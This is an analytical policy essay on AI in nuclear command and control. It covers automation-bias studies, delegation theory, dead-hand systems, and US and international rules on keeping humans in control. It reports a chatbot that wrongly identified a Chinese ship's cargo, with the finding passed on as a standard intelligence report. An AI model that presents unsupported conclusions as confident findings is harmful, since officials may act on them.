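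Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for aversion to AI and overreliance on it among 1,000 adults from each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Each person identified aircraft in a national security scenario with help from a human or AI adviser. People with the least background in AI were slightly more likely to be averse to it. Those with a little more background relied on it too much, and this overreliance leveled off among those with the most. People's answers also depended on the difficulty of the task and on whether the researchers described the adviser as highly competent.

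If this pattern holds for officials, a short briefing on AI could make them worse at using it, by giving them confidence without teaching them when to doubt. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because participants came with their existing knowledge of AI, and those who knew a little may have differed in other ways from those who knew nothing. Horowitz and Kahn also chose a task that fairly junior personnel would do, and argued that the public was a reasonable stand-in for them. That argument is weaker for a president or a four-star general.

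Later work with future officers was more encouraging. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports on the same experiment at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025, which 236 of 529 invited cadets completed. Each cadet identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. Compared with 702 members of the earlier public sample who were similar in age and education, the cadets were less prone to automation bias and better at judging when to trust the algorithm. The researchers had thought cadets might be more prone to the bias, since officers expect to fight at high speed and may not understand AI's limits.

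Kahn and colleagues think training may explain the difference but say they can't prove it. Timing is another possible explanation. The public sample had answered by mid-2023, when chatbots were still new to most people, and the cadets had nearly two more years to see AI make mistakes. The cadets were also volunteers from one country, while the public sample came from nine. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that soldiers simply obey machines.

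Neither experiment involved a nuclear decision, but two findings from other research suggest that automation bias would be hard to avoid in nuclear warning. Horowitz and Kahn cite evidence that time pressure makes the bias more likely. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a machine that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A good nuclear warning system would be right almost every day for decades, so its operators would have little practice doubting it.

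Evidence from actual wars is disputed. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites a report by the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine that Israeli personnel in Gaza often acted as a "rubber stamp" for a targeting system called Lavender, although it was wrong as much as 10 percent of the time. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide are likely incorrect. In their view, the army's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. If so, operators may have been applying a threshold their superiors had set in advance, rather than trusting the system too much.

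### Petrov's decision

The best-known case of a person overriding a nuclear warning system dates from 1983. According to Keating, a computerized Soviet system detected what looked like an American missile launch. Stanislav Petrov, the officer who had to respond, believed the alarm was false and chose not to alert his superiors. He was right, and some people credit him with saving the world.

Petrov, the usual example in arguments for keeping a human in the loop, was part of the warning system and had no right to decide on retaliation. By not passing on the alarm, he kept it from the leaders who did have that right. This was real authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense, and he used it without his superiors knowing there was anything to decide. If the missiles had been real, the same choice might have deprived the Soviet Union of its chance to respond before they landed.

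An AI filter that discards false alarms would be doing Petrov's job. It might do the job better, since it could check an alarm against far more data in a few minutes than an officer could. But Petrov could have changed his mind or telephoned someone if something else had looked wrong, and his superiors could have questioned him afterward about his reasons.

People who trust their own judgment over a computer's, as Petrov did, have also overridden machines that were right. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output.

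Trusting the computer has also killed people. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot air-defense missiles contributed to three deaths. The crews' established practice was to default to the automated settings. A rule to always trust the machine would have helped only on the Vincennes, and a rule to always doubt it would have helped only with the Patriots. Petrov's success is therefore weak evidence that having a person at the console makes a system safer. That person also needs a good way to tell whether a particular output is wrong.

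### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulating in the US military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. In September, CNN revealed that the report was false and that an analyst had used AI to produce it (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

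Their account rests on four unnamed people familiar with the episode. According to the extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), two sources said armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and two said military planes were in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and found that the analyst had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo.

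Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, gives the fullest summary of how this happened. The analyst, who worked for a special operations command, asked the chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and reached its conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which apparently made it look like any other intelligence product.

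CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying and, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), did not specify where it was bound. Neither Schuler nor The Straits Times names the chatbot or says how senior the officials who had approved the operation were. It is unclear what made someone check the report in time. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. That the report "almost started a war" is one source's opinion. Boarding the ship could have led to fighting, but China might only have protested.

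Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence to let inspectors general investigate. In their letter, they were more cautious than CNN, calling the episode a "potential AI-hallucination." IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material the senators released does not independently confirm the reported failures.

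Keating calls the case a textbook example of automation bias, but that describes only the analyst, who seems to have trusted the chatbot too much. The people planning the operation apparently learned about the chatbot only when they looked into the report, so until then they were trusting an analyst. Teaching commanders to be skeptical of AI would not have helped them, because they didn't know AI was involved.

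Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who runs a wargaming program at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to mention how uncertain their sources are. She thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident in an assessment while knowing less about where the data came from.

In the published story, an adviser gave an answer without indicating that it lacked the information to do so, and a chain of people came close to acting on it. They caught the mistake because they could still check the underlying intelligence before boarding the ship. A president with six minutes would have far less opportunity to check. The story involved no nuclear command system, so it provides little evidence of how often missile-warning software would fail.

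### Does better warning give leaders more control?

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, anticipated this kind of failure months before it happened. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), he argues that banning AI from launch decisions is the easy part. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and many more sensors, networks and intelligence tools feed into them or could. Even if officials keep AI out of NC3 proper, AI in these neighboring systems will influence what leaders believe about a crisis, possibly without their knowing it.

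He describes how a small error could grow. One model misreads some data, a second model takes the first one's output as input, and an analyst uses a third to summarize the result. By the time the summary reaches a senior official, no one may remember that the original finding was doubtful. An adversary could also start the process deliberately, for example with fake audio of a political leader or disinformation designed to corrupt warning indicators. Automation bias would make people less likely to notice.

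Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. This is hard to reconcile with the American use of older, rule-based AI in early warning and with Strategic Command's plans, unless he meant only newer models that would take part in the decision itself. His argument doesn't depend on this claim, since he is mainly concerned with the systems around NC3.

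Those who favor AI in early warning can reply, with good reason, that it could strengthen control. Agahi points out that satellites and radars produce more data than analysts may be able to process in a crisis. Software that combined the data faster and ruled out false alarms would let them concentrate on credible threats. She doesn't claim that leaders would gain time, but the argument needs only that further step. If the warning teams finish two minutes sooner, the president can use those two minutes to ask questions, call another government or wait for radar. Shanahan himself accepts that better early warning could be stabilizing, though he thinks the risks are greater if AI makes nuclear decisions much faster or reduces human involvement in a launch.

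Aghion and Tirole's model helps to show when each side is right. For the president who is independently informed in 20 percent of cases (*E* = 0.2), advice determines the decision in 72 percent. If a new AI model raises the adviser's *e* from 0.9 to 0.99 but gives her no extra time, that figure will rise to 79 percent, and she will have less real authority than before. If the AI model also saves enough time to raise *E* to 0.4, the figure will fall to 59 percent. The break-even point is an *E* of about 0.27, so in this example a fairly small gain in her own information would outweigh the adviser's improvement.

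For that to happen, the president has to get the minutes that the software saves. Commanders in the Iran war used at least some of the time they saved to do more. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which combines data and helps to identify targets, gave senior commanders in minutes information that used to take hours or days. According to Keating, American forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day. One was an elementary school in Minab, where the strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children, probably because someone had fed the system outdated data. A president deciding whether to retaliate has no list of targets to work through, so she might be more likely to spend the extra time thinking. But military planners could also treat faster warning as a reason to demand a faster decision.

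She also needs a source of information that doesn't depend on the model. Today infrared satellites and radars can check each other. Suppose each reports a nonexistent attack once in 1,000 checks, for unrelated reasons. Both would then be wrong once in a million checks. Now suppose a single model processes both feeds, and a fault in it makes both show a nonexistent attack once in 10,000 checks. The president would then see a false confirmation about 100 times as often. Designers could avoid this by processing the radar data separately and showing her whether the two sources agree, instead of giving her one combined score.

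Shanahan suggests requiring officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Disclosure would have helped with the Chinese ship, since the people planning to board it would have known to check the chatbot's work. It would help less in a missile attack, because a president who learned that AI had contributed to a warning might have no time to find out how. And if every report carried the same label, officers would probably stop noticing it.

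Shanahan notes that a leader who wants to launch before enemy missiles land may have minutes to decide, while other decisions may allow days or weeks. With days, a president can have analysts who don't use the model check its findings, and AI is then likely to leave her better informed and still in control. With minutes, she will probably have to accept the warning or wait for the attack to be confirmed on the ground. She can accept the risk of waiting if she is confident that enough of her weapons would survive. Shanahan warns that an adversary might use AI to find missile submarines and mobile launchers, which could undermine that confidence. A leader who feared losing them might feel she had to act on a warning she could otherwise have waited to confirm.

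Governments could measure how much real authority their warning software has. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, while allowing for proposals that subordinates never make because they expect to be overruled. For a machine, a simple count would mislead, because officers who never overrule it may have an excellent system or may have stopped checking. Commanders could tell which by planting false outputs in exercises and recording how many the officers catch under realistic time limits. Shanahan considers exercises crucial but insufficient, since no simulation can reproduce the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis. Officers might also catch only the kinds of error that the exercise designers anticipated.

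## Which governments have reason to automate

A government that doubts its weapons would survive an attack has a reason to build a machine that retaliates if its leaders die. Another may want machines because it distrusts the officers who would otherwise hold the weapons. Feaver's 1992/93 article on new nuclear states covered both worries. He was predicting when leaders would rely on officers, but his reasoning also helps predict when they would rely on machines.

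### Feaver's two predictions

Feaver thought a new nuclear state would fit its weapons into the power structure it already had. He predicted that stable civil-military relations would lead to delegative control and volatile ones to assertive control. As Arceneaux quotes him, relations are stable when the army is strong and fairly independent but stays out of politics. They are volatile when a country has a history of coups, or when its leaders have politicized the army by using extraordinary measures to control it. Rulers can safely let officers hold usable weapons only if they trust them not to stage a coup.

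He also predicted that leaders would delegate more as "time-urgency" increased, because the extra steps of assertive control take time. Time-urgency is the degree to which leaders need the arsenal ready for immediate use. It depends on how likely they think war is, how vulnerable their weapons and command system are, and what they want the weapons for.

### The test in South Asia

In 2015, Arceneaux tested both predictions on India and Pakistan. Neither country had a working nuclear force when Feaver wrote, so he could not have built his theory to fit them.

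India kept its nuclear weapons firmly in civilian hands. The military's nuclear command needed permission even to deal with the civilian agencies for atomic energy and defense research. The theory clearly predicts delegation instead, because India had stable civil-military relations and was under time pressure. Its army had never attempted a coup, even after a humiliating defeat by China in 1962 that many Indians blamed on the prime minister and the defense minister, and the country faced strong rivals on its borders.

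Pakistan's generals have seized power several times since 1958, so Feaver would have predicted assertive control under his first prediction. Arceneaux instead classed Pakistan as strongly delegative. The country's highest-ranking officer could also legally replace the prime minister as head of the nuclear command authority if civilian leaders seemed "incapacitated or compromised." Arceneaux concluded that civil-military relations and nuclear control were related in the opposite way from what Feaver predicted.

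He found time pressure a weak predictor. Pakistan was weaker in national power than India, and India was weaker than China, on an index that averages a country's share of the world's steel production, energy use, military spending, military personnel, total population and urban population. India and Pakistan share a border, and each relied heavily on one way of delivering its weapons, aircraft in India and land-based missiles in Pakistan. As he saw it, they were under similar pressure but made opposite choices, so pressure could not explain the difference.

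India is good evidence that stable civil-military relations don't always produce delegation. But India and Pakistan differ in so many ways that comparing them can't establish that coups lead to delegation.

The test of time pressure also left out the purpose of each country's weapons, which is part of Feaver's definition. Indian doctrine is mainly about retaliation, which can wait. Pakistan's short-range missiles are meant to stop an invading army, so they are useless if permission to fire comes too late. On that measure Pakistan is under more time pressure, and it delegates more, as Feaver predicted. Arceneaux saw the short-range missiles as a result of the army's political power. That may be right, but then the army's power and the time pressure occur together, and a comparison of two countries can't show which one explains the delegation.

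The result on civil-military relations depends on how one describes India and Pakistan. Feaver's reasoning is about rulers who fear their officers. In Pakistan the officers have often been the rulers, and a general who gives weapons to his own army is not giving them to a rival. India's civilian rulers feared their army. They had lowered the rank of its leaders after independence, and their worries grew after the 1962 defeat and the first coup in Pakistan. Both countries fit Feaver's reasoning if the test is whether rulers feared their officers, rather than whether the country had had a coup. But this defends the theory only after the fact, so it would need to be tested on other countries.

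In 2021 Arceneaux proposed a theory with three interacting factors: a stronger neighbor, domestic threats to the regime, and the army's independence. He noted that earlier theories could not predict what a state would do when foreign and domestic threats gave it opposing incentives. He tested his theory on India, Pakistan and Britain. If each factor is either present or absent, there are eight possible combinations, and three countries can cover at most three of them.

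### What changes when a machine can do the work

With only human officers to rely on, Feaver's two predictions give these results:

| | Rulers trust their officers | Rulers fear their officers |
|---|---|---|
| **Plenty of time** | Mostly delegative | Assertive |
| **Little time** | Strongly delegative | The predictions conflict |

A ruler who is short of time and afraid of his officers faces the most severe form of the always/never dilemma. How much a machine would help him depends on which of the three views of automation is right.

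Suppose a machine is as much a delegate as a general is. Time pressure is then a reason to automate, because the machine can act at once. Fear of officers is not a reason, because a ruler who fears his officers wants to keep the launch decision for himself, and the machine would take it from him. Automation should therefore be most common among governments that are short of time, whether or not they trust their armies.

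If automation gives power to the people who configure it, a ruler gains nothing by taking the launch keys from his generals and letting the same generals set the machine's thresholds. He has reason to automate only if he has engineers he trusts more than his officers, perhaps in the ruling party or the security service. Pakistan's leaders had a related worry, that equipment meant to give them more control would also give control to its foreign supplier. Arceneaux reports that Pakistan hesitated to adopt American coded locks and related devices because it feared the American parts would leave its arsenal inert.

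If automation strengthens the leader's own control, time pressure and fear of officers are both reasons to automate. A machine can act as fast as an officer with advance permission, and it can't seek power for itself. In that case, the ruler in the bottom right of the table has both reasons and should be the most eager to automate.

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green proposed both motives in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019). They expected that countries that doubted their ability to retaliate would accept more of the risks of automation, while countries that felt secure, such as the United States, would see less need for it. They also suggested that a regime worried about a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that "a small number of trusted agents" could keep control.

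This argument fits best with the view that automation strengthens the center, and it shares that view's weakness, since the agents who run the machine for the ruler could turn it against him. Horowitz and colleagues reasoned about incentives and did not test their expectations on a set of countries.

### Russia, China, Pakistan and North Korea

The Soviet Union is the best-documented case, and it supports time pressure as a motive much better than fear of officers. Perimeter was built because Soviet leaders feared a decapitating strike. Remote launch bypassed the crews, but the General Staff ran it. A party leader who mainly feared the generals would have been unlikely to give them the controls, so any distrust behind remote launch may have been the generals' distrust of their own subordinates.

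Russia still has some of the same incentives. *Nukes and AI*, a ChinaTalk interview, says that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States doesn't. This is an opinion about what Russia needs, not evidence of what it has built. Russia is also developing nuclear-armed underwater drones, which have no crew to refuse an order or defect. Horowitz and colleagues thought that states might use uncrewed nuclear vehicles to make retaliation more certain, but that the vehicles might also go out of control or be hacked.

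China's leaders supervise the army closely but plan to retaliate only after absorbing an attack, so they have been under less time pressure. They belong in the top right of the table, where their traditional practice of storing warheads apart from missiles guards against unauthorized use and an automatic launcher adds little. China's arsenal is on course to grow from roughly 600 warheads to about 1,500 by 2035. A larger force would be harder to destroy in one attack, which should reduce the time pressure further. But if more warheads leave central storage, leaders will have more officers to worry about and more reason to want good locks on the weapons.

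Pakistan would have little time to respond to an attack, and its army dominates nuclear policy. Generals who trust their own officers can give them usable weapons in a crisis, and outsiders expect Pakistan's generals to do roughly that. They therefore need an automatic launcher less than a civilian government would if it had equally little time and feared its army.

North Korea seems the closest case to a ruler with two reasons to automate. Kim Jong Un faces much stronger enemies and, as Narang argued, may have to give his missile units the ability to fire in case he later loses contact with them. An automatic launcher would let him retaliate without trusting those units. But he would need sensors and communications good enough to stake his survival on, and a poor country may not have them. The theory suggests that he has a motive to automate, but this isn't evidence that he has done so.

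These four cases are a weak test because nuclear command is secret and several judgments rest on expectations about how a government would behave in a war. Even official statements are hard to compare. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, found limited clarity about governments' positions on human control and about what the key terms mean.

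### Automation as a threat

A leader might also automate to frighten an opponent. Suppose a country invades its neighbor and threatens nuclear war if anyone interferes. Carrying out the threat would probably bring nuclear retaliation, so the opponent may not believe it. The risk of retaliation wouldn't stop a computer from launching unless someone programmed it to take that risk into account. The leader could therefore make a suicidal threat believable by handing the launch to a computer, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window.

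In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested this idea with three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that President Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO was using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin kept the decision to launch. In the other, he announced that AI would launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detected such an attack. British and American intelligence confirmed that he had switched the system on.

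| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| **Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely?** | Yes, by 12 points | Yes | No, about 39% either way |
| **Did it make people less willing to attack?** | Yes | Not clearly | Yes, by about 9 points |
| **Did it make an accident seem more likely?** | Yes, by 13 points | Yes | No |

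In the 2023 experiment, 20 percent of participants strongly opposed a NATO attack when the threat was automated, compared with 11 percent when Putin kept the decision. But 42 to 47 percent still supported attacking. The researchers had also expected automation to make people see Russia as more threatening and want more military spending, but they found no significant difference on either, perhaps because a nuclear threat of either kind was already alarming.

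The later experiments omitted a sentence stating that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Without that sentence, the effect on the public's willingness to attack was no longer statistically significant. Perhaps people back down mainly when they believe nobody can call off the launch. This is only a guess, because an effect can lose significance without really changing, and the members of Parliament did respond to the new wording.

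The parliamentary result is also odd because the members thought Russia was no more likely to use nuclear weapons with an automated system, yet they were less willing to attack. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have felt less sure of their estimates, or found backing down easier to justify to voters. Both explanations are plausible, but the nine-point shift amounts to about ten of the 117 members, and this was the only one of the three outcomes on which automation made a significant difference.

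*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the study, also reports reactions to a vague warning that didn't mention nuclear weapons. Members of Parliament put the chance of nuclear use at 34 percent after the vague warning and at about 39 percent after an explicit nuclear threat, whether or not it was automated. A leader could therefore get most of that increase by making an explicit threat without giving up the decision to use nuclear weapons.

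*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, August 2026) restates the two researchers' findings for a wider audience. It opens by reporting that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. This overstates the results of the three experiments, because the members of Parliament didn't find automated threats more credible, and the effect on willingness to back down was uncertain for the public in 2024. Schwartz and Horowitz also usefully distinguish Perimeter, which was for retaliation, from a system for protecting a conquest.

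The experiments measured how the targets of a threat react, not whether leaders would want to make one. Participants were also told that the system was switched on. A real leader would have to convince an enemy of this, perhaps by demonstrating the system, and the enemy might suspect a hidden off switch. Perimeter could not have served as such a threat while it was secret.

Using automation as a threat conflicts with using it for central control. A ruler who automates to keep control wants to be able to stop the machine, but one who automates to frighten an enemy wants the enemy to think he can't. The second ruler could bluff by announcing an automatic launcher while secretly keeping an override. Otherwise, he has to give up the decision to launch for the threat to work. In that case, the view of the machine as a delegate fits better than the other two.

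### Teams with a vulnerable command system

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) used a wargame to study players who had reason to doubt that their own weapons would work. The game had 580 players in 115 teams. Most players were American, and about one in six reported nuclear expertise. Each team acted as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbor. In the first scenario, the neighbor stirred up a revolt and took over a border region. In the second, it invaded and prepared its nuclear forces.

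The researchers varied what the teams knew about cyber weapons. Some teams learned that the neighbor could probably hack their command system and stop them from launching, and that they had no clear fix. Some learned that they could do the same to the neighbor. Others learned both, or neither.

No team that could be hacked but could not hack its neighbor used nuclear weapons, although these teams should have been the quickest to do so if vulnerability makes leaders desperate. Their players often said that being vulnerable had made them more cautious. In the second scenario, 21 percent of the teams that could hack without being hacked used nuclear weapons, as did 11 percent of the teams where both sides could hack each other. No other team used them in that scenario, and no team used them in the first.

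Many vulnerable teams protected their ability to retaliate by pre-delegating nuclear use to lower commanders or automating it. Schneider and colleagues don't report how many teams did so, or how many chose a machine over an officer. They looked for these choices in the teams' written plans, which can be hard to interpret. One team planned to "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces," which might mean a machine or officers with instructions to retaliate if they lost contact with the government. Another team wanted to bring its command system to "an autonomous level," which is just as unclear.

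In a third plan, the team gave lower-level commanders permission to retaliate for a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, and planned to tell the neighbor it had done so. This might deter a hacker, but it would also let a commander start a nuclear war over a computer failure that looked like hacking.

The game therefore supports Feaver's prediction that vulnerability encourages delegation, though without a count we can't tell how strongly. It is weaker evidence that vulnerability encourages automation. One player wrote that the vulnerability encouraged both "autonomy of nuclear command" and a return to analog equipment, which makes sense because a digital launcher might be open to the same hackers. The game also couldn't test whether fear of officers encourages automation, since nothing in the scenario gave teams a reason to expect a coup. That fear matters because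 a ruler who has it might have to automate, even though a cabinet that trusts its commanders can deal with vulnerability through pre-delegation.

### An American dead hand

In a 2019 article in the online journal War on the Rocks, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed that the United States build a machine of this kind, arguing that it might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence." As Schwartz and Horowitz summarize the case, hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and nuclear underwater drones leave much less time to respond to an attack. An enemy might think it could cripple the American command system before anyone ordered retaliation. An automated response would make retaliation more certain and so discourage the attack. Lowther and McGiffin later argued that the need had grown.

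Few specialists agree, even among those who want more AI in nuclear forces. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, whom Schwartz and Horowitz quote, see benefits in using AI for early warning and for finding weaknesses in a command system. But they insist on a human in the loop for choosing targets and using the weapons, because they think accountable people should make the moral judgment.

Another objection is that the machine might fail. Schwartz and Horowitz point to the automated flight-control system behind several fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and to the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs briefly wiped out about a trillion dollars in value. The market recovered, but a nuclear strike could not be undone. They also describe VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials fed it selective data that tended to confirm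 their fears, and its biased output contributed to a nuclear scare in 1983. An American system would have the same problem if the people choosing its data already expected an attack.

Lowther and McGiffin could answer that human command can fail too, and that a system nobody expects to retaliate might invite the attack it is meant to prevent. This is the best argument for their proposal, but it is stronger for a country with a few vulnerable weapons than for the United States. American missile submarines at sea don't have to fire before enemy missiles land, so the United States has less to gain from a faster response.

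The experiments on automated threats don't help much either. They tested a threat to use nuclear weapons first to defend a conquest, and people have good reason to doubt such a threat. A threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack on one's own country is already much easier to believe, so automating it can add less credibility.

The argument for an American dead hand is also that time is short, not that American officers cannot be trusted. By Feaver's reasoning, a government that is short of time but trusts its officers should delegate to them. Eisenhower did so, which left the decision with commanders who could have noticed that an explosion was an accident.

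## What rules on human control settle and leave open

An American dead hand would violate the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, in which the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" to begin or end nuclear use, as ExecutiveGov quotes it. Other governments have since made similar promises, and Congress has passed one provision on the subject and debated several more. Almost everyone drafting these texts agrees that humans should stay in control, but the texts differ on which human, which step of a nuclear order that person controls, and whether the promise covers the warnings, advice and settings behind the order.

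### What governments have promised

The posture review identifies the president as the person who decides, but the human in the loop could be anyone, including a warning officer or a missile crew. The review covers more steps than most later texts, since "informing" includes warning and advice, and "executing" includes sending the order and launching the missiles. But it promises a human only for "critical" actions, so an official who considers discarding false missile tracks routine could automate it completely and believe he had kept the promise.

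A president can replace a posture review without asking Congress. So far, officials in the Trump administration have repeated the promise to keep a human in the loop, though not always in full. General Cotton repeated nearly all of it to the Senate in 2025. The senior defense official who spoke to the Washington Post in 2026 promised a human in the loop only for decisions to use nuclear weapons, which may not cover the work that informs those decisions.

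Britain and France joined the United States in a very similar pledge in 2022, at a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The pledge refers to "sovereign decisions" without specifying who makes them. Britain went further that year in its own policy on military AI, promising "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times. That promise comes closest to Feaver's idea of assertive control, because it calls for control by a politician and not just any person. It is consistent with the letters of last resort only if a prime minister can exercise political control through a letter after her death.

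In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their one-sentence statement has no legal force. It would allow a machine to produce the warning, rank the options and fire the missiles, as long as a person made the decision. Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea joined neither this statement nor the one by the three Western powers.

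The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution in late 2025 calling for human control and oversight of nuclear command systems that use AI. It covers more of the command system than Biden and Xi did, but Assembly resolutions don't bind states, and the United States and Russia voted against this one.

### What Congress has enacted

Congress addressed AI in nuclear command in the fiscal year 2025 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), its yearly defense policy law. The provision, listed in the AI policy database AGORA as *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, has two parts. The first is a "sense of Congress," an opinion without legal force, which favors AI for securing communications and early-warning networks, for planning, and for modeling how weapons work.

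The other part is a statement of policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards." It lists the functioning of weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President." A positive action here is a deliberate one, such as turning a launch key. The provision therefore protects the crew's part in a launch more clearly than it protects the president's judgment. Replacing the crews with an AI model would conflict with it, but giving the president a model whose advice she always followed might not.

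The clause on validating messages is also relevant to the hypothetical model that checks whether a voice giving a launch order sounds like the president's. If the model wrongly rejected the president's order, it would compromise one of the listed safeguards. But the provision contains no ban, spending limit or penalty.

*U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, a press release from the campaign group Encode, makes the provision sound stronger than it is. Encode describes it as ensuring that final authorization "remains firmly under human control." The statutory wording is "should not compromise," and it protects human action in carrying out the president's decision, not in making it. Encode also calls the provision the country's first policy on AI in nuclear command, but it is at most the first statute, since the posture review came two years earlier. Encode is right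 that the provision leaves room for AI in early warning.

### The bans that Congress has considered

The Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023, a bill by Senator Markey and three colleagues, would have gone beyond a statement of policy by cutting off federal money. Its scope differs from that of the posture review, although ExecutiveGov describes the bill as turning the review into law. According to a news story reposted by techyes, the bill would have stopped autonomous systems without meaningful human oversight from launching a nuclear weapon or from acting to "select or engage targets" for a launch. Neither prohibition covers warning, which the posture review covers through the word "informing."

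In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee added to its draft of the NDAA for fiscal year 2027 a categorical ban on using AI or autonomous technology for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" (Liang 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The Republican majority accepted the language, which came largely from a bill by two senior Democrats. The committee did not include a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill that month. Under the draft, planners could therefore let a model choose the targets as long as a person decided to launch.

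Press accounts leave some doubt about how absolute the ban is. Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes a ban on using AI for nuclear launches or lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment." If that qualification applied to nuclear launches, AI could take part in the decision whenever officials judged human involvement sufficient. Liang reads the ban more strictly, with no such exception for nuclear weapons. Under either reading, a president might challenge the ban on the constitutional grounds that Deeks and Waxman described.

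The ban then stalled with the rest of the bill. On July 14 the Senate voted 50 to 46 to begin debate, short of the 60 votes needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The House passed its own version that month. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, were still comparing the House's bill with a Senate bill that had been approved only in committee. A week later, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress urged lawmakers to put strong AI rules into the final act.

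| Text | Standing | Which human? | Which step? | Warning, advice and settings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US posture review, 2022** | Executive policy | The president decides; anyone can be in the loop | Informing and executing | Warning and advice if "critical"; no mention of settings |
| **US, British and French pledge, 2022** | Political promise | Anyone | Informing and executing | As above |
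| **Biden–Xi statement, 2024** | Political promise | Anyone | Deciding | No |
| **NDAA for 2025, section 1638** | Law, but only a statement of policy | The president decides; anyone can execute | Validating and executing orders | Favors AI in warning and planning |
| **UN resolution, 2025** | Not binding | Anyone | The command system generally | In broad terms |
| **Block Nuclear Launch bill, 2023** | Never enacted | Anyone with "meaningful" control | Choosing targets and launching | Targeting only |
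| **Senate committee's ban, 2026** | Not yet law in October 2026 | Anyone | Deciding to launch or detonate | Only in separate rules for all military AI |

### A human, but which one?

A head of government could send ten brigadiers to the border with assembled nuclear missiles and no coded locks, and tell each of them to fire if he judges that the country's survival is at stake. This is close to the arrangement that Narang feared in Pakistan, where each brigadier would have his own red line. It is about as delegative as nuclear command can be, yet Biden and Xi's sentence and the Senate committee's ban would both permit it, because no machine takes part in the decision, the order or the launch.

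Now suppose that each brigadier gets a tablet with software that estimates the chance that the enemy will reach the capital. If all ten trust the software, the contractor who built it has some influence over every launch. This would still satisfy both texts, because a human makes each decision.

An extremely assertive system can break rules that the brigadiers' system satisfies. Suppose only the president can decide to launch, and her missiles fire by remote command with no crews. Biden and Xi's sentence allows this, but it seems to conflict with the posture review's commitment to keep a human in the loop for executing her decisions. If the launch equipment used AI, it would also conflict with section 1638. Rules that keep humans involved in carrying out an order preserve the crew's chance to refuse, which limits the leader's control. A state can comply with rules on human control at either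 end of Feaver's spectrum.

Some American lawmakers have specified which human they mean. *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), a one-page summary from Sen. Slotkin's office of a bill from March, says the decision to launch "should remain solely with the Commander in Chief, not machines." Read literally, this would also rule out the instructions Eisenhower gave his commanders. But the sentence explains a ban on AI, which would not itself stop a president from giving general permission in advance.

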